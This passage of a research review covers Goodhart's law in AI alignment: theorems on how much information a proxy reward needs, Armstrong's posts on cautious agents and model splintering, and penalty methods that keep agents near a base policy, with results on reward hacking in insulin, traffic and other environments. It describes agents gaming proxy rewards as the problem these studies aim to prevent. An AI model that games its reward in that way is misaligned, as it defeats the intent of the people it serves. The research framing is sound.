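For example, a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal value of 0.01 make D about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is within reach only one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The bound divides by a because any single safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to include safe alternatives for whatever environment the agent finds. For a coding agent, whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

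On this measure, the answer to a yes-or-no question adds at most one bit on average, so the strong Goodhart condition would be nearly worthless if the theorem applied to the corrected objective V + W′. But the theorem assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment, as when designers write it down before the agent has learnt anything about the world. V + W′ generally violates this assumption even when V satisfies it, because both π∗V and C depend on what the agent can do in its environment. The theorem would apply to V + W′ only if the designers worked out a single W′ in advance and kept it.

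The exception matters because in this model the default, the uninformed baseline policy, is useless but harmless. If the objective is allowed to depend on the environment, it can reward whatever outcome the default leads to, and the designers need to convey almost nothing about the true reward. The agent then does only as well as the default.

V + W′ may not achieve even that. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, which is the extreme case of the near-copy problem. An agent that learns that its favourite outcome is bad has no reason to think worse of its second choice. In the version of the theorem that allows generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, the agent would think worse of the other outcomes in the favourite's group, but not of any outside it. Marklund and colleagues expect the number of bits to remain prohibitive in that version too,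 since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

Their third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents that do not maximise so hard. However few bits the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit does better than the default if the agent pursues it weakly enough. The theorem requires only that some of the policies that look best to an uninformed agent may in fact be better than others. The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely noise with a trace of the true reward, and an agent that departs only slightly from its uninformed starting point. The theorem doesn't specify how weak the optimisation must be. It goes against Armstrong's hope that the most powerful agents would benefit most from knowing about Goodhart's law, since here a small amount of information is useful to an agent because its optimisation is limited.

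All three theorems concern an objective that the designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent could instead keep revising its objective as it works, by taking feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and inferring people's preferences from its surroundings. The designers would then need to supply information only about the situations that arise.

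## Armstrong's later posts and methods that use a default policy

Armstrong's October argument showed that an agent can learn something from its designers' fear of Goodhart's law. In December 2019, he asked what the designers must believe about their own values for that fear to make sense.

### When going all one way is right

Armstrong's example was a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can stay or move one square. One candidate reward gives 1 for every turn on the left-hand square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right-hand square. The robot assigns the left-hand reward a probability of 50.1% and the right-hand reward 49.9%. It never finds out which is correct, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

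Armstrong argued that this policy is correct even for someone who cares only about the right-hand reward, although it looks like a Goodhart failure because a tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore one reward completely. Suppose that person must choose a rule for the robot before knowing which reward will turn out to be more probable. The rule "maximise the more probable one" gives an even chance of earning a point every turn, which averages 0.5 points per turn. A robot that shuttles between the two ends spends only a quarter of its turns at the right end, so it averages 0.25. Longer stays at each end bring the average closer to 0.5 but never above it.

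Armstrong concluded that people fear this behaviour because they know things about human values that the example leaves out. For example, the true utility will probably start with a low probability, because what people want is complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple objectives, including unsuitable ones. At worst, the true utility isn't among the candidates at all. Armstrong thought this was probably the most important problem to solve.

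The true utility may also be hard to optimise. Raising a variable labelled "flourishing" is easier than helping people flourish, and an agent that maximises a Bayesian mixture of candidate utilities puts its effort where it gets the most return. Designers can reduce this bias by rescaling the candidates to a common range, although every standard rescaling adds small distortions.

Finally, human values have diminishing returns. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. Armstrong found that the robot then visits both ends infinitely often, as long as it gives each reward some probability and discounts the future at all. But if it gives the right-hand reward a probability of 1%, under this formula it stays on the left for more than 10⁴² turns before its first visit to the right. One commenter also noted that an agent that doesn't know how fast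 returns diminish will average over the possibilities, and those with slowly diminishing returns will probably dominate the average.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot can partly satisfy both candidate rewards at once. Armstrong added a square where the left-hand reward is 0.7 and the right-hand reward is 0.5, and another with the figures swapped. At the original probabilities, the first square has an expected reward of about 0.6 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the far left, so the robot compromises. It would do so as long as neither reward had a probability above 62.5%. But if the figures are 1.5 and −0.1, the expected reward is about 0.7, and the robot chooses a square that harms the right-hand reward. If that reward is the true one, people would have been better off with a robot that stayed in the middle and did nothing.

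Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the robot in this example can't learn which reward is correct. If an agent can gather information about this, it is almost always a mistake to settle on the most likely reward, or the average, and optimise that. Armstrong agreed.

Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, gave the agent a way to learn. The post is written from the point of view of an AI that has learnt to walk through a maze to a red door. It is now in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training doesn't settle whether it should look for doors or for red things, so it visits both, and it has reason to ask its designers which they meant. If they also tell it that they fear Goodhart effects, it infers that its true reward has diminishing returns, has been given too low a probability, or is on the wrong scale.

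In the October post, the fear of Goodhart effects ruled out some discrepancies. Here the agent can infer from it that something is wrong with how it weighs its candidates, but not which of the three faults it has. Each fault needs a different remedy. For example, the agent should spread its effort if returns diminish, but give the complicated candidates more weight if the true reward has too low a probability.

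### How cautious an agent should be

Other researchers had proposed agents that optimise their proxy less strongly. A *quantilizer*, for example, ranks its policies by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It behaves like a maximiser when q is close to zero and randomly when q is 1. A *pessimistic* agent has a similar parameter that sets how much weight it gives to bad possibilities.

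Armstrong's *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (April 2020) argues that nobody has a principled way to set these parameters. True utility may collapse as soon as q falls below a certain value, or q may have to be lower than that before the agent does anything useful. The designers can't tell which is the case without knowing the true utility, so the setting they choose may be disastrous or useless.

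Armstrong also asked what a cautious AI should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The AI should leave the button alone if it starts a launch and press it if it cancels one. No general level of caution gives the right answer in both cases. The example is also a problem for any method that treats doing nothing as a safe default, because leaving a cancel button alone would let the launch go ahead.

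A different way to be cautious is to maximise the *minimum* of the candidate utilities instead of their average, so that the agent guards against whichever candidate is worst off. Armstrong compared the two in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (July 2021), using a model with three kinds of variable. Valuable variables add to utility in proportion to their size. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, wipe out all that value if they go negative. Dangerous variables, such as one that measures suffering, do rapidly growing harm as they fall. If the agent knew which variables mattered, its utility would be

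(Σ valuable) × (1 if no necessary variable is negative, otherwise 0) − Σ e^(−dangerous).

The agent has a list of candidates of each kind and knows how many on each list matter, but it doesn't know which ones.

Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate variables are necessary. If one candidate goes negative, it has a 5% chance of being one of the five, so the mixture loses 5% of the value. The minimum loses all of it, because some guess about which five matter includes that candidate. An agent that maximises the minimum will therefore never let any of the hundred go negative. Armstrong considered this excessive, especially if the list is very long and only one item on it matters. And if one candidate is already negative, the agent will give up almost any amount of value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

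The mixture also has a weakness when the agent is powerful. With the same hundred candidates, a plan that sacrifices 50 of them has only about a 3% chance of sparing all five that matter. But value has no upper limit in this model, so an agent maximizing the mixture will prefer that plan if it multiplies the valuable variables by more than about 36, even though few people would accept a 97% chance of losing everything for a 3% chance of that gain.

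Armstrong's general argument covers cases like this one. If designers have a good reason to think that the minimum is safer, that reason is knowledge about what could go wrong and how bad it would be, and they can include it in the mixture. In this case, they could set an upper limit on value. The agent can then weigh the danger against other things instead of avoiding it whatever else is lost. Armstrong described the argument as "not fully proven" and allowed that a cruder rule could be safer in practice, because people may make mistakes by trying to be too clever when they write down all their trade-offs.

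The argument seems right, but it helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of. The usual reason for preferring a cautious rule is that it may also protect against dangers nobody has thought of. Armstrong answered that nobody has shown why the minimum would do so.

One reply gave a case in which the minimum does have a clear justification. A vehicle has to get from A to B, every route crosses places where there could be landmines, and an opponent has a limited number of mines to lay. If the driver can't predict where the opponent will put them, the game-theoretic choice is to plan for the worst possible placement, because the opponent is trying to find it.

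A simpler version with two routes and one mine shows why a mixture may not be enough. A driver who thinks each route is equally likely to be mined has no reason to prefer either, and might as well always go left. An opponent who works this out will always mine the left route. The driver does better by tossing a coin, but the even odds give the driver no reason to prefer that to always going left. Armstrong's argument therefore needs an exception for opponents who respond to the agent's choice, as in adversarial Goodhart.

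### Variables that are missing from the model

Armstrong conceded that all these methods fail if the agent's model lacks something that matters. If an AI's objective refers only to world GDP and human survival, no function of those two quantities will make it care whether people are happy. Averaging the candidate objectives or taking their minimum doesn't help, because none of them includes happiness.

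This is why Armstrong was working on *model splintering*. It happens when people state a goal in terms of one imperfect model of the world, and they or the AI later move to another imperfect model in which the goal no longer has a clear meaning. For example, a classifier learns to count "rubes", which in training are always red, smooth cubes. Then it is given a red cube covered in fur. It could count red objects or smooth ones, and either rule fits its training. Armstrong's more serious example was an ancient Greek AI that Homer had programmed to increase people's honour. Honour once seemed to be a single thing, but has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and several other ideas that no longer go together. Armstrong expected the same to happen to happiness.

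Armstrong admitted that one can always describe such a change in Bayesian terms once one knows the missing feature. The hard part is finding the feature and deciding what to do with it. Splintering also suggests how cautious an agent should be. It should become cautious when the natural ways of extending its goal start to disagree, and more cautious as the disagreement grows, rather than use a fixed setting. One commenter doubted that an agent would notice every such situation before it did harm. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and that he was mainly interested in what the agent does next.

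Armstrong next worked on *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. By the time of his 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he had left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was working on the problem at a company called Aligned AI.

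The company tested its method on CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rewards fit two goals, getting the coin and going right. Ordinary agents learn to go right, so they miss the coin when it is somewhere else. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that their agent learnt to go for the coin without any new reward information. According to Fortune (2023), it needed 50 examples of levels with the coin in different places, and Armstrong hoped to reduce that number to zero.

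In another version, the agent finds the two possible goals by itself and then asks a human which is right. Aligned AI measured how far each agent beat a simple one that only moves and jumps to the right. On this measure, the version that asked a human did more than four times as well as a standard agent, and a cautious version that pursued both goals without asking did twice as well as the standard agent.

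One bit is enough here, despite Armstrong's 2019 joke about single bits, because the agent has already narrowed the possibilities to two. The result is less informative about missing variables, because the coin was on the screen throughout training. The agent only had to notice that the coin might matter, rather than come up with an idea like happiness starting from GDP.

Demski's *Learning Normativity* (November 2020) takes a different approach to the same difficulty. It links to *All I know is Goodhart* and sets out a research agenda for agents that learn correct behaviour from people. The follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, starts from the premise that designers have no perfect loss function to optimise, and calls uncertainty about values the classic response to this problem.

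But an agent that is uncertain about values needs a method for learning them, which may also be flawed. Demski's agenda assumes that human feedback is imperfect and that Goodhart's law applies at every level, including how the agent learns values and how it learns to learn them. People can't give separate feedback on infinitely many levels, so Demski wanted feedback on one level to inform the others. In the October argument, the agent doubts its proxy but trusts its probability distribution over the discrepancies. Under the agenda, it would have to be able to revise that distribution too.

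### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan started from a different kind of knowledge, which is how well the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if this correlation is r across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In their definition of reward hacking, the base policy takes the place of Armstrong's default and also determines where the proxy deserves trust. Doing nothing would be a good default for Armstrong but nearly useless as a base policy, since it would show how the proxy behaves in only a handful of situations.

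Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) use the base policy to limit the agent. The agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. They measure this departure by comparing the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares how likely the two policies are to take each action in a given situation. This works less well when small changes add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy on any single action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, which the occupancy measure detects.

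They also replaced the usual measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which gives a much larger penalty when the agent spends time in situations that are rare under the base policy. If the agent spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1% of its time, the χ² divergence is about 24 and the KL divergence about 1.6. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, χ² rises to about 2,500 and KL to 3.9.

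Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, an agent that improves the proxy by one standard deviation at a χ² of 2 is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.19. At a χ² of 4 the bound is negative, so the agent may be doing harm.

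This method handles near-copies of the proxy-maximising policy better than Armstrong's does. A near-copy also spends its time where the base policy rarely goes, so it incurs a similar penalty, and nobody has to specify in advance which policies go wrong in similar ways. But the theorem covers only policies that stick to things the base policy does at least occasionally. An agent can't safely discover a completely new way of doing something, so the base policy needs to be fairly capable already.

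The table shows the median true reward in the five environments where Laidlaw and colleagues found reward hacking. For language models the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so the columns in that row differ only in whether the penalty uses KL or χ².

| Environment | Base policy | Action penalty (KL) | Occupancy penalty (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
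| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not trained |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every environment. For insulin dosing, it closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but for pandemic restrictions it closed only about 11%. These results are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and designers who have only a proxy couldn't identify that strength because doing so required the true reward.

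Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, brought the minimum back. Their agent maximises its reward under the worst reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They worked out what that worst case is for any policy, which gives a different lower bound:

true improvement ≥ r × proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy improvement)²).

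For policies that improve the proxy, this bound and the earlier one are both positive exactly when the proxy improvement exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². So both methods certify the same policies as better than the base policy, but they rank those policies differently.

In tests on the same five environments, the new method did better in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's agents still entered situations that the base policy never visits. The network that estimates the difference between the two policies had too little training to detect this, and training it for longer helped.

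A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the agent doesn't have to guard against absurd reward functions. This version did best when the assumption was correct, but it did worse when the true reward depended on features that were absent from training. The general version did only slightly worse in that case. This is some evidence against Armstrong's view that a minimum offers no particular protection from what the designers have left out, although here the agent also had a base policy to stay close to.

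Both methods still need a value for r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it, which was Armstrong's complaint about quantilizers in 2020. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. At 0.9, a policy counts as safe if its proxy improvement is at least 0.44 times √χ², but at 0.3 the improvement must be at least 0.95 times √χ². The improvement can't exceed √χ², so at 0.3 the agent has to reject nearly every change that does anything besides raise the proxy.
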